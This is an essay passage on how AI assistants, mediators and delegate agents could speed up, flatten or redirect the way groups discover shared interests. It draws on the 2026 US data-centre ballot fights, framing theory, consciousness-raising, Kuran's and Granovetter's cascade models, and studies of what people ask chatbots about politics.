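# How AI intermediaries could change the way groups discover their shared interests

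## How groups come to see themselves as having shared interests

A group interest is something the members of a group have reason to want together, whether or not they have recognised it. Tenants with the same negligent landlord have one, and so do the patients of a hospital that is about to close. People usually discover these interests by talking to others in the same position, which sociologists have studied for decades, mostly under the headings of collective identity and framing. AI systems are now part of these conversations. A tenant can ask a chatbot whether the landlord is breaking the law, have it write the complaint, and perhaps one day send a software agent to the tenants' meeting. An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between people in political talk by drafting, explaining, summarising, mediating or speaking for them.

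People who share a condition have to take several steps before they can make a shared demand. Someone has to notice that others have the same problem. People have to name the problem, settle who counts as "us", agree on what to ask for, and choose someone to speak for them. The order varies, and groups often return to an earlier step, as when an argument about the demand reopens the question of who belongs, which can easily happen. An AI intermediary could affect any of these steps, so it helps to look at a real case before asking what it would change.

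### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large computing sites that run AI and most other online services. They voted against data centres on 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1bn site, residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

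Opponents of new data centres came from both parties. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, while still voting for Republican candidates. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes a July survey of 3,424 adults in which about six in ten Americans supported a limit on new data centres, with majorities in both parties. Because ballots are secret, nobody can say exactly how each party's voters split on the local measures. The evidence for cross-party opposition comes from surveys like these and from who organised the opposition.

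Ohio offers quite good evidence of that second kind. *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center battle* (Hsu, 2026) profiles Nick Owens, a lawyer in Brown County who leads an effort to halt the largest sites. *Inside Ohio's Revolt Against Data Centers* (Gearino, 2026) reports that urban and rural residents, Democrats and Republicans, were pressing local governments for bans and gathering signatures for a statewide measure, led by an eclectic group from the rural south of the state. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Conserve Ohio, a grassroots movement, as bipartisan. The group backed charter amendments against the largest sites in ten cities and villages and won all ten, several with more than 70% of the vote. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than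 half of the measures nationwide began as citizens' initiatives rather than with officials.

These people shared a demand much more than a reason for it. In the July survey, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, points to electricity costs and local control. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans had connected the issue to their schools, because the people who said there was no money to keep schools open were giving billions to data centres. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every one. Mahoney traces the national fight to Memphis, where Black-led groups had challenged pollution and the lack of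 public oversight around a site of Elon Musk's xAI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement, in which people settle what to do while still disagreeing about why, an "incompletely theorized agreement".

Opposition to local data centres grew surprisingly quickly in 2026. In January, 28% of Americans opposed having one within three miles of their home, and by October half did, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Sam Chen, a Republican strategist in Pennsylvania, said that the jobs sound fine to voters at first, but they change their minds when they find out about the water and power a data centre uses.

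The parties were taking up the issue over the same months. By late October, 579 advertisements in battleground races had mentioned data centres. Virtually all were hostile, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. Nearly half of Americans by then named Republicans as the party most eager to build, up from 38% in January. *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) reported in July that opposition had risen among voters of every leaning, while *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in the same month that attitudes had become more polarised. These findings are consistent if opposition rose in every group but rose more among Democrats. The "unexpected alliances" described in *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) were real, but they may not last once voters associate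 the issue with one party.

There is no evidence that AI assistants caused any of this. The reporters describe door-knocking, petitions, public hearings and campaign advertising, and ordinary explanations like these are sufficient. The puzzle, which predates AI, is how people who disagree about most of politics came to want the same thing.

### Do groups discover their interests or make them?

One answer is that people share an interest before they recognise it. If a data centre raises electricity bills, it raises them for Republicans and Democrats alike. On this view, once the developer arrived, the affected residents had a common interest because of where they lived, and organising only made them aware of it.

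Karl Marx gave the classic account of the view that people's position gives them shared interests before they recognise them. *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) argues that industry had placed a mass of workers in a common situation with common interests. This made them a class in relation to capital, but not yet a class "for itself". Later writers call such a mass a class in itself. In the course of struggle, the workers unite and come to recognise and pursue the interests they already had. Marx knew that a shared position does not always lead to this. *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) describes French smallholding peasants who lived in almost identical conditions but had few dealings with one another, like potatoes in a sack. They could not press their interest in their own name, so somebody else had to represent them. Even in Marx's theory, then, whether people come to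 recognise and pursue their shared interests depends a good deal on their contact with one another.

Resource mobilisation theory, which shaped American research on social movements from the 1970s, took a similar starting point for more practical reasons. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, were willing to assume that any society contains enough discontent to supply a movement. What varies, and what therefore needs explaining, is money, staff, organisation and access to the media. (They also allowed that organisers sometimes create grievances, which sits awkwardly with the picture of a theory in which grievances are simply there. Summaries tend to leave this out.)

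European sociologists who studied the peace, environmental, women's and gay movements doubted that shared interests start from a shared position in the economy. People in these movements held different economic positions, and much of what they fought over was who they were and how they should live. This line of work became new social movement theory. Alberto Melucci, the Italian sociologist at its centre, argued that sociologists should explain how a collective actor forms instead of assuming that it exists. People construct a "we" by working out their goals, their means and their surroundings together, by keeping up the relationships in which they do this, and by investing emotion in one another. On this view, people may already have problems such as bills, noise or dry wells, but they have no shared interest to discover until they go through this process.

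The discovery view accounts well for the role of personal experience in opinions about data centres. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, that many Americans now judge data centres from having lived near one. Mary Fisher, a Republican retiree in Jacksonville, Florida, had seen none built in her neighbourhood, and told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that the matter had not come to her attention as something to worry about.

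This account explains the polls less well. Opposition to data centres nearly doubled between January and October, though most Americans did not get one within three miles of them in that time. Part of the rise surely fits the account, because proposals were spreading and people were learning facts about their own situation. But a farmer and a climate activist could both know the facts about water and still not see that they are on the same side, or know whether to ask for a ban, a cheaper tariff or a share of the profits.

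In October, Donald Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend", and wrote that very unpopular data centres had become extremely popular once the two sides struck a financial deal. Such deals could help test what interest residents share. If they want to avoid the burdens a data centre places on them, a large enough payment should end the opposition. It should work much less well if they have come to want a say in whether the data centre is built at all, which is how Mahoney describes the demand that Black environmental activists have made for generations. Trump's post, as POLITICO quotes it, names no town and gives no figures, so it is not enough to test this.

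Francesca Polletta and James Jasper (2001), in *Collective Identity and Social Movements*, warn against assuming that identity always comes first and interests follow. Older theories held that interests produce identities, and simply reversing the order still assumes that causation runs the same way in every case. Sometimes a law or an employer puts people into a category, and they organise around interests that the category gave them. Sometimes people who already feel they belong together work out afterwards what they want. Polletta and Jasper ask researchers to identify the circumstances in which each relation holds. Data centres seem to be a mixed case, in which many of the burdens already existed but people had to form the coalition and work out its demand.

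The dispute over whether groups discover their shared interests or form them by talking matters a great deal for AI. If groups discover them, a tool that helps people do so sooner is mostly a convenience, and one can ask whether it found the right ones. If groups form them by talking, every participant, including an AI, influences what the group ends up wanting.

### Identity, and places to form one

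Polletta and Jasper define collective identity as a person's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a broader community, category, practice or institution. A person with this connection counts herself as one of the group, thinks she owes the others something, and feels warmly towards them, though she may never have met most of them. The idea is easy to over-apply. Someone can vote for a charter amendment because of her electricity bill without feeling connected to anybody, and researchers can't use exit polls to tell her apart from the people who spent their summer gathering signatures.

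Verta Taylor and Nancy Whittier (1992) identified three components of collective identity in a study of lesbian feminist communities in the United States.

Boundaries are the social, psychological and physical structures that mark a group off from those who dominate it. The women in their study built bookshops, festivals and other institutions of their own. In the data-centre fights, the boundary separated residents from developers and the officials who backed them, regardless of political party. This put some residents, such as those hoping for construction work, in an awkward position.

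Group consciousness is the interpretive framework that grows out of a group's struggle to define and pursue its interests. In one small example, people in Texas connected school closures with subsidies for data centres. Neither fact implied the other, but once people had linked them, they saw a zoning question as a question about who gets looked after.

Negotiation covers the symbols and everyday actions that members of a group use, in private and in public, to resist the way others see them. Yard signs are one example. People who object to a project near their homes are usually dismissed as caring only about their own backyards. Larry Shank resisted that view, whether or not he meant to, when he asked the supervisors of a Pennsylvania township, "Would you want this built in your backyard?" and added that it was literally going in his.

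Sara Evans and Harry Boyte (1986) used the term "free spaces" for settings that ordinary people control, away from those with power over them, where they can try out ideas they would not risk elsewhere. Black churches before the civil rights movement are the standard example, and the consciousness-raising groups of the women's movement are another. Polletta later objected, with some justification, that writers had applied the term to very different settings, and that the effects depend on the kind of ties between the people inside. Close-knit local groups are good at mobilizing members, but their members tend to know the same things. Far-flung networks bring in ideas and news of opportunities. Groups that try to treat members as equals are good at coming up with new claims about who "we" are.

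Local government meetings are not free spaces in the strict sense, since officials run them, but they can still serve one purpose of a free space by quickly showing residents that others share their complaints. Fortune (2026) described once-quiet municipal board meetings filling up with angry residents. A conversation with a chatbot is away from the neighbours and the mayor, though not from the company that runs the chatbot, so a person may well say things there that she would not say in public, but she does not meet others who share her complaint.

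In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), John Dewey argued that a public forms when people perceive that they are affected by transactions they had no part in, and want some lasting means of controlling the consequences. For example, a farmer's sale of land to a developer is private so long as it affects only the two of them. If it also changes other people's water supply and power bills, those people can become a public by recognising their common problem and acting on it together.

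Dewey's account handles the dispute over whether interests are given or made fairly well, because the consequences are real before anyone notices them, while the public forms only afterward. Dewey worried that modern industry harms people in ways they cannot trace to a cause, which keeps them from recognizing themselves as a public. He proposed improving the methods and conditions of debate, discussion and persuasion. AI has an obvious possible role here, and Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han have built an argument about AI and democracy on Dewey's proposal.

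### How a complaint becomes a frame

Framing theory tries to set out in detail how the discussion should go, which Dewey said little about. The sociologist Erving Goffman used "frame" to mean a scheme of interpretation with which people recognise and label what is going on around them. Scholars of social movements adopted the word in the 1980s. A collective action frame is a shared account of what is wrong, who is to blame, what should be done and why people should join in. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) argue that activists have to produce these accounts, in competition with those of opponents, officials and the media, and that the accounts do not arise automatically from people's circumstances.

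Framing involves three tasks. The first, diagnostic framing, identifies the problem and assigns blame. People can agree on the problem but disagree about who or what caused it. Peace groups in the 1980s variously blamed the nuclear threat on moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, or one or both superpowers. People may also be angry at someone other than those they hold responsible. Dutch farmers in a study by Bert Klandermans and colleagues held the European Union responsible for their troubles but were angry at the Dutch government. In the data-centre campaigns, people could blame the developer, the utility, the mayor, the president or the technology billionaires, but a local vote allows them to act together without choosing among these.

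Prognostic framing proposes the solution. Benford and Snow note that the diagnosis tends to narrow the range of solutions that look reasonable, as it does with data centres. If the problem is the price of electricity, making the companies supply their own power might solve it, and the Trump administration reached voluntary agreements with them to do so. If the problem is that outsiders decide what happens to a town, those agreements don't address it, and the town needs a veto.

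Motivational framing gives people a reason to act instead of waiting for others to do it. Robert Benford found that activists in the disarmament movement talked about the severity of the threat, its urgency, the effectiveness of acting, and the duty to act. The more severe and urgent they made the threat sound, the less effective any action such as leafleting seemed, so they emphasized duty instead. A local ballot measure has less of this problem because the danger is nearby and the vote is winnable.

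A frame is more than the sum of what individuals think, because people negotiate it. Oliver and Johnston's *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* recounts an experiment in which William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina (1982) observed this. The researchers had groups of strangers make statements on camera, and the participants gradually realised that someone was manipulating them into saying false things for deceitful use in a lawsuit. It mattered for rebellion that somebody announced the injustice in front of the others, because private unease does not have the same effect, even if everyone in the room feels it.

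Much framing is more deliberate than that. MediaJustice's *The People Say No* (2025), a toolkit for opponents of data centres, has a part called "Reframing the Story", complete with a messaging worksheet, a factsheet and role plays. David Snow, Burke Rochford, Steven Worden and Benford (1986) distinguished four ways in which organisers bring their own account into line with what potential supporters already believe:

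- Frame bridging links people or groups whose views already fit but who have no connection with each other. Putting an Ohio farmers' group in touch with a Memphis clean-air group would be bridging.
- Frame amplification takes a value or belief that people already hold and makes it vivid. "Local control" needs little explanation in a small town, only a reason to come to mind.
- Frame extension stretches the account to cover concerns that the organisers did not start with but that possible recruits care about, as when an environmental campaign takes up household bills.
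- Frame transformation changes how people see the matter altogether. What they took for bad luck, or for the price of progress, comes to look like an injustice.

Frame transformation requires listeners to change their minds, while frame bridging does not. This difference is worth remembering when the speaker is an AI.

A frame resonates when it convinces and moves the people it addresses. Benford and Snow argue that resonance depends on credibility and salience. A frame is credible when its claims are consistent with each other and with what its promoters do, when events seem to support it, and when the speaker has some standing with the audience. It is salient when it concerns beliefs that are central to people's lives, fits their everyday experience, and resembles stories already familiar in their culture. On this account, a lifelong Republican has an advantage in telling other Republicans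 that a data centre is a bad idea, quite apart from what he says. It is unclear what standing an AI system has with them, and this probably depends on whether they know that it wrote the message.

The evidence for framing theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Benford (1997), one of the theory's founders, complained in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* that he and his colleagues had not shown that collective action frames affect mobilisation at all. They mostly studied single cases, usually successful movements, and inferred that what the leaders said had caused the success. They rarely studied frames that failed. Researchers had also named dozens of frames, such as "killer drunk", "feuding neighbors" and "devil's bargain", without learning much about how framing works. Benford also criticised the literature for treating frames as fixed things, describing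 them as if they could act, reducing them to individual psychology, focusing on leaders over followers, and writing as if each movement had a single frame.

Reasoning backwards from a campaign's success to its message is a real risk with data centres. The campaigns won 40 times out of 41, so whatever the campaigners said will look like a winning message. The only failure, Harwood, is a poor comparison because voters there were deciding on an extra review of industrial projects in general.

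Oliver and Johnston raise a different objection, that researchers had begun to use "frame" for what is really ideology. An ideology is a connected theory of society together with values and conclusions about what to do. A frame is closer to a way of presenting an issue. Their example is abortion in the United States, where opponents drew on a religious view of sexuality, procreation and killing, physicians on their professional authority, and feminists on a woman's control of her own body. Both sides then presented their case in the language of civil rights, as a right to life and a right to choose. Anyone who equates frames with ideologies cannot describe this case, because people with opposing ideologies used the same frame. Oliver and Johnston also think that talk of resonance treats the spread of ideas as marketing, in which leaders put the right spin on an issue for an audience whose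 beliefs don't change, and that it leaves out thinking, arguing and educating.

That last criticism seems right, and it applies to AI. A chatbot that rewrites a resident's letter in terms of property rights changes the letter's frame, but the resident's ideology may stay the same or may start to shift towards the view in the letter she signed. Framing theory provides good categories for describing the rewrite, but it is much less useful for predicting how the rewrite will affect her or her readers. Predicting those effects requires experiments.

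### What an AI intermediary could change

AI intermediaries come in several kinds, and they stand at different distances from the people whose talk they carry.

| Kind | What it does | In a dispute over a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Writing aid | Drafts or rewrites what a person wants to say | Turns a resident's notes into a letter to the council |
| Explainer | Answers questions and summarises an issue | Tells her why her electricity bill has gone up |
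| Conversation partner | Discusses the issue with her, back and forth | Argues with her about whether a ban is fair |
| Mediator | Works between several people, often towards a text they can all accept | Writes a joint statement for farmers and commuters |
| Delegate agent | States views, negotiates or votes on a person's behalf | Bargains with the developer's agent over noise and water |

One product can play all of these roles, but the distinction is still useful because the role determines what a person can check. She can read the letter before she sends it. With an explainer, she has no draft of her own to compare with the answer, and a delegate agent may commit her to something she has never read.

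Three effects are possible, and researchers need a standard for judging each. Speeding up means shortening the time between a shared condition and a shared claim about it. In a data-centre case, a researcher might measure the time from when a developer files its plans to when residents put their names to a common demand. Four hundred letters written by chatbots in a night would not count as a common demand if none of the four hundred residents knew about the others. Showing a speed-up would also require a comparison with similar towns where people had no such help, since opposition in 2026 was rising fast for other reasons. A shorter time is not always better, because the Republican lawyer and the environmentalist may learn that they can get along during some of those slow evenings in the township hall.

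Flattening is the loss of differences between groups, or of differences within a group's account of itself. Flattening between groups would occur if Ohio farmers wrote about land and Black voters in Florida wrote about bills and pollution, but their letters became interchangeable after both used the same writing aid. Flattening within a group would occur if the letters of farmers who worry about wells and farmers who worry about land prices all ended up expressing worry about "community impact". Either can happen without the other. On any numerical measure, the total variance in a set of texts is the variance between the group averages plus the average variance inside the groups, so a single diversity score can stay level while one part shrinks and the other grows. People who talk to each other also converge, so measuring the AI system's effect requires a comparison with what similar people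 would write after the same amount of talk without it.

Redirection is a change in which groups form, or in what they come to demand. An AI system can cause it most obviously through directional bias, a systematic shift towards one side of an issue when the system rewrites or explains what someone said, but there are also less visible ways. Asked about a high electricity bill, a system might suggest a better tariff and some insulation, or it might mention that the neighbours' bills have gone up too and that the council meets on Tuesday. Both answers are true and neutral on data centres, but if a million people received the first, fewer publics in Dewey's sense would form than if they received the second. Pluralistic alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems serve people whose values differ, mostly treat the groups as already known and would not detect that fewer had formed.

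How people judge redirection depends partly on the old dispute about interests. Those who think a group's social position determines its interests can call a redirected demand a mistake and assess how far it differs from the real one. Those who follow Melucci see no earlier, truer demand to compare it with, and human organisers with messaging worksheets also redirect people all the time. On that view, the best available standard is probably whether members would still support the demand after hearing one another out and learning what part the AI system had played in it.

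## Finding out that other people have the same problem

A person can live with a problem for years without knowing that it is common. She may blame bad luck or herself until she talks to someone else who has it.

### Consciousness-raising

The women's movement of the late 1960s turned this kind of talk into a method. New York Radical Women, one of the first women's liberation groups in the United States, was planning a public action early in 1968 when a member, Anne Forer, said they had more to do in "raising our consciousness". Kathie Sarachild recalled the meeting in *Consciousness-Raising*, based on a talk she gave in 1973. Forer said that to be attractive, women played dumb, agreed with everything and went without the glasses they needed, because men did not find their real selves attractive. Sarachild had already read and thought a good deal about the oppression of women, but Forer's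 account still struck her as new.

At the next meeting Peggy Dobbins suggested studying the research on biological differences between the sexes. Sarachild objected that opponents could always find other studies to quote. The group decided to start from its members' lives, taking one topic at a time, such as childhood, jobs or motherhood, and to test whatever they read against their own experience.

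In *The Personal Is Political* (1970), Carol Hanisch describes a meeting where every woman answered a question from her own experience, such as what happens to a relationship when the man earns more, and the group then tried to generalise. Sarachild's outline, *A Program for Feminist Consciousness Raising*, includes a step for finding the common root when women's accounts seem to be opposites. A woman who resents staying at home and a woman who resents having to go out to work may have the same problem, but nobody would discover this by looking for similar complaints.

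By 1970 the method had spread to groups in every major American city, according to Temporary Services' *Consciousness Raising* (2017). Freedman notes in *A New Era of Consciousness Raising* (2013) that most groups used variations on Sarachild's programme. Women came with troubles they had expected to work out alone and found, in Hanisch's words, that "personal problems are political problems". Hanisch thought the most valuable effect was that they stopped blaming themselves.

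Other radicals called this therapy. Hanisch replied that therapy assumes somebody is sick and looks for a personal cure, while these women needed to change their conditions. Her objection to therapy also applies fairly well to chatbots. A woman who tells one that she is exhausted by housework is likely to get sympathy and a plan for her week.

Hanisch's group needed about ten months to state its analysis. If the members had gone by majority opinion at the start, she wrote, they would have demonstrated against marriage, having babies, housewives and women who wore makeup. She later thought these were the wrong targets, so in her view a faster group would have made a worse demand. Hanisch and Sarachild were organisers defending their method, and nobody compared its results with those of a group that stopped talking after a month.

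### Why shared discontent stays hidden

Many of the women in these meetings had not yet thought of their troubles as a grievance, but other people know what they want and keep quiet about it. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people express a preference in public that differs from their private one. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was privately telling associates that the Shah would probably survive.

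In Kuran's model, each person compares what she gets from publicly backing the government with what she gets from backing the opposition. Let x be her private preference, from 0 for the government's position to 1 for the opposition's, and let S be the share of people she expects to side with the opposition in public. Her two payoffs are:

- backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

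The functions f and F stand for the company, safety and reputation that each side's supporters enjoy, and each grows with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of saying what she really thinks. She changes sides in public when the second sum becomes larger than the first. Neither sum includes her chance of changing the government, because one person's influence is too small to matter to her.

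The important term for AI is S, the opposition's expected support, because it is only an expectation. If people learn that many others are hiding the same view, S rises and a few of them speak up, which raises S for everyone else. In one of Kuran's examples, everybody joins if S passes 20%, but below that S sinks back to zero. In another, no revelation of any size would start a revolution, because too few people want change badly enough given the rewards for loyalty. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* turns the theory into a computer simulation that varies how much each citizen knows about the whole system, and it reproduces the pattern of rare but sweeping cascades.

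Kuran wrote about dictatorships, where people risked prison for opposing the government. An Ohio resident who opposes a data centre doesn't face that risk, but if her neighbours hope for construction jobs, she may well keep her opinion to herself. The neighbours who privately agree with her then never find out.

Kuran also takes private preferences as given, so his theory fits this resident much better than it fits the women in Sarachild's group. An AI system that counted complaints could show the resident that other people have the same one, but it could not count problems that people had not yet recognised as something to complain about.

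### One threshold in a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had worked out a simpler and more general version of this process a decade earlier, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, a person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. At that point, she begins to gain more than she loses by joining.

If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts first. The person with threshold 1 sees one person acting and joins, then the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are acting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the person with threshold 0 would act, because nobody else would be willing to be second.

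| People already acting | People willing to act, original group | People willing to act, changed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

For everyone in a group to act, the group's number in the second or third column has to be larger than the number in the first column at every step. The changed group's number is too low in only one row. The average threshold is nearly the same in both groups (49.5 and 49.51), yet anyone watching would think the first group was furious and the second had one eccentric in it.

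An assistant could start the cascade in the changed group with very little information. Suppose one of the two people with threshold 2 asks it about the problem, and it truthfully tells her that somebody else has privately complained of the same thing. If she counts this person along with the one who is already protesting, she joins. Two people are now protesting in public, which is enough for the other person with threshold 2, and the remaining 97 follow. This depends on her treating a private complaint as equal to a public act. She may not, because someone who is afraid of protesting alone wants others beside her and may give little weight to a report on a screen. In the model, a false report would start the same cascade.

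An assistant could also stop the cascade in the original group by solving one person's problem. If it gets the person with threshold 0 a refund and she loses interest, nobody else acts, though the other 99 are as unhappy as before. In general, if the assistant settles the complaint of the person with threshold k, exactly k people act, because the next person needs to see k + 1 others act first. Settling one complaint at random would therefore cut turnout by about half on average. The drop could easily be larger, since the people who are most bothered seem likely to look for help first. The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar point in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), arguing that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that the business then stops hearing their complaints.

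Kuran tells of a nineteenth-century socialist who saw a friend giving coins to a beggar and cried, "Don't delay the Revolution!" Kuran thinks this was bad social science, because misery alone does not cause revolt. In Granovetter's model, the coins might still delay the revolution if that beggar would have been the first to revolt.

Real groups are probably less fragile than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) kept the thresholds but let people occasionally act too early or fail to act when their threshold was met, with an average error rate of 3%. They drew groups of 100 from a bell curve of thresholds centred on 25, one of Granovetter's unstable cases. Without errors, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With errors, participation reached 100% within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early and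 restarted a stalled cascade. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, but groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before.

If this is right, the danger from settling one complaint depends on the size of the group. It could end a protest in a building with ten flats but would hardly affect one in a city. But an assistant with millions of users settles thousands of complaints, which lowers the general level of interest, and random impulses do not restore it.

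These are all simulations. Granovetter did not test his model on data, and researchers can rarely measure a person's threshold before that person acts. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) complains that commentators lost important parts of Granovetter's idea when they applied it to the "Facebook Revolution" of the Arab Spring. It would be easy to make the same mistake with chatbots. The model shows how a small piece of information could have a large effect, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

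### The case for speeding up

AI makes several parts of this first step easier, most obviously search. A resident may find out within a minute why her electricity bill has risen and who is contesting the increase, which partly addresses Dewey's worry about harms that people cannot trace. With AI translation, warehouse workers who speak four languages between them can now read one another's complaints without waiting for a bilingual colleague to pass them on. An assistant could also ask a tenant whether she would like to hear from others in the building who have the same problem, though it would need everyone's permission first. It might even find a common root in complaints that sound different, which was an aim of Sarachild's programme and is something a keyword search can't do.

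Easier communication has sped up mobilisation before. In *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), the political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg contrasted two ways that large numbers of people come to act together. In collective action, the familiar way, an organisation recruits people, persuades them to share an identity and gets them to contribute when they would rather leave the work to others. In connective action, people pass on their own versions of a simple idea through their social networks, which do much of what an organisation would have done. One of their main examples is Spain's *indignados*, who filled city squares in 2011 while keeping parties and unions at a distance. Another is Occupy Wall Street's slogan "We are the 99 percent", which people could attach to their own stories about debt or a lost job without first agreeing on a programme.

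Generative AI fits connective action well because it lets people produce a personal version of a shared idea with almost no effort, though it may also change what their complaint says. But connective action depends on people showing these stories to one another. An assistant speeds this up when it helps someone write a post, but not when it only answers their story privately.

Fast mobilisation also has drawbacks. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that older movements learned to make decisions together through the tedious work of organising, and that protests which grew very quickly online often lacked this ability when they needed to change tactics. Hanisch held a similar view of her ten months.

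### The case for slowing down

A tenant who asks a chatbot why her heating is off probably gets better advice about the boiler than her neighbour could give. But if she had asked the neighbour, both of them would have found out whether they had the same problem.

People learn much of what they know about each other's problems incidentally, when someone asks for help. Shop stewards and local councillors hear complaints from many people, so they notice patterns and can introduce people who have the same problem. A chatbot answers each user separately and mostly suggests things they can do alone, and the user never learns that anyone else has asked.

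The company that runs the chatbot can look across many users' conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish studies that sort enormous numbers of private conversations by purpose, using automated methods meant to protect privacy. A company able to do this could in principle also see that four hundred people in one city had asked about the same landlord in a week, which those people could not see themselves. Only the provider would then have the information that Kuran's citizens lack.

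Telling users how many others share their problem can expose those people. If an assistant reports that one other person in a small office has complained about the manager, the manager can probably guess who. The usual protection is to publish a count only once it reaches some minimum, say twenty. In a city, this only delays the report until twenty people have asked, but in an office of twelve the count never appears, even though one more person matters most in a small group.

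### What people ask chatbots about politics

Surveys show that many Americans now use chatbots, but fewer use them for politics. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults had used one, up from 33% in 2024. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February.

Pollsters disagree widely about political use:

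- In April, 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), which leaves as many as 44% who do so at least occasionally.
- In May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, with young voters and voters of colour the most likely to, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).
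- Only 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter, in a poll described in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*.

The wording explains some of the gap, but the gap is too wide to treat any one of these figures as the true rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested in July that the midterms might be the first US elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers. On the eve of the vote, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Both articles are about voters consulting AI on their own, which seems to be the normal case.

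*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) provides the best evidence on what people type to AI. Zu collected 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets covering 2023 to 2025, used two language models to label the users' messages, and checked the labels against 3,000 messages coded by hand. Politics, broadly defined to include dealings with public agencies, came up in 3.9% of conversations. In 64.7% of the almost 249,000 political messages, users asked for information or an explanation. They asked for help with writing in 13.0%, and for work on a document, such as a summary or translation, in 11.8%. Opinion and argument made up 9.4%. Mobilisation, party organising and help with public agencies or the law together made up just over 1%.

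That last figure is the closest measure of people using AI to organise, and it is tiny. It may be somewhat too low, because a request to draft a petition could count as writing, and the automated labels for purpose matched the human ones only 64% of the time. The datasets also include only people who agreed to release their conversations or shared them publicly, so they are not a representative sample of all users. Providers' own studies, as Zu summarises them, also describe mostly practical use, though their figures are not specific to politics. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that 93% of conversations with its model Claude produced an artefact, such as an explanation or a document.

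In the only dataset Zu studied that records users' locations, politics made up 4.0% of conversations in authoritarian countries and 3.1% in democratic ones. This would be expected if people use private chats to voice discontent they dare not express openly, though people who reach a public chatbot in an authoritarian country may simply be more political to begin with.

For the other result, Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump. The share of US users' political conversations in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, with no clear change elsewhere. Many of these users presumably felt much the same as one another, but they were telling an AI.

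Whether that slows anything down depends on what they would have done otherwise. Zu notes that chatbots take on requests that might have gone to search engines, agency websites, human helpers or "nowhere at all". Someone who would otherwise have kept a complaint to themselves at least learns that there is something to complain about, but if they would have told a neighbour or a union representative, everybody else with the same problem loses out. The logs do not record what users would have done without a chatbot. Given the 1% figure, assistants were probably not bringing many people together by 2025.

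No study appears to have measured directly whether AI makes groups form faster or slower. Researchers could test this by having an assistant in randomly chosen towns tell users roughly how many people nearby have asked about the same problem, then checking whether people there make shared demands sooner than people elsewhere. Outside researchers would need a provider's cooperation, because they cannot see users' complaints.

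## Putting a grievance into words and assigning blame

People can know that others share their problem and still have no word for it. In the 1970s, Carmita Wood quit her job in Cornell University's nuclear physics department after her boss repeatedly made sexual advances to her. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had to explain why she left. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, recounts that Wood could not find the words, cited "personal reasons", and did not get the benefits.

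Women who took up her case planned a public meeting and needed something to write on the posters. They had been saying "sexual intimidation" or "sexual coercion", and neither seemed quite right, until one of them suggested "sexual harassment". (Susan Brownmiller tells the story in her 1999 memoir *In Our Time*.)

### Missing words

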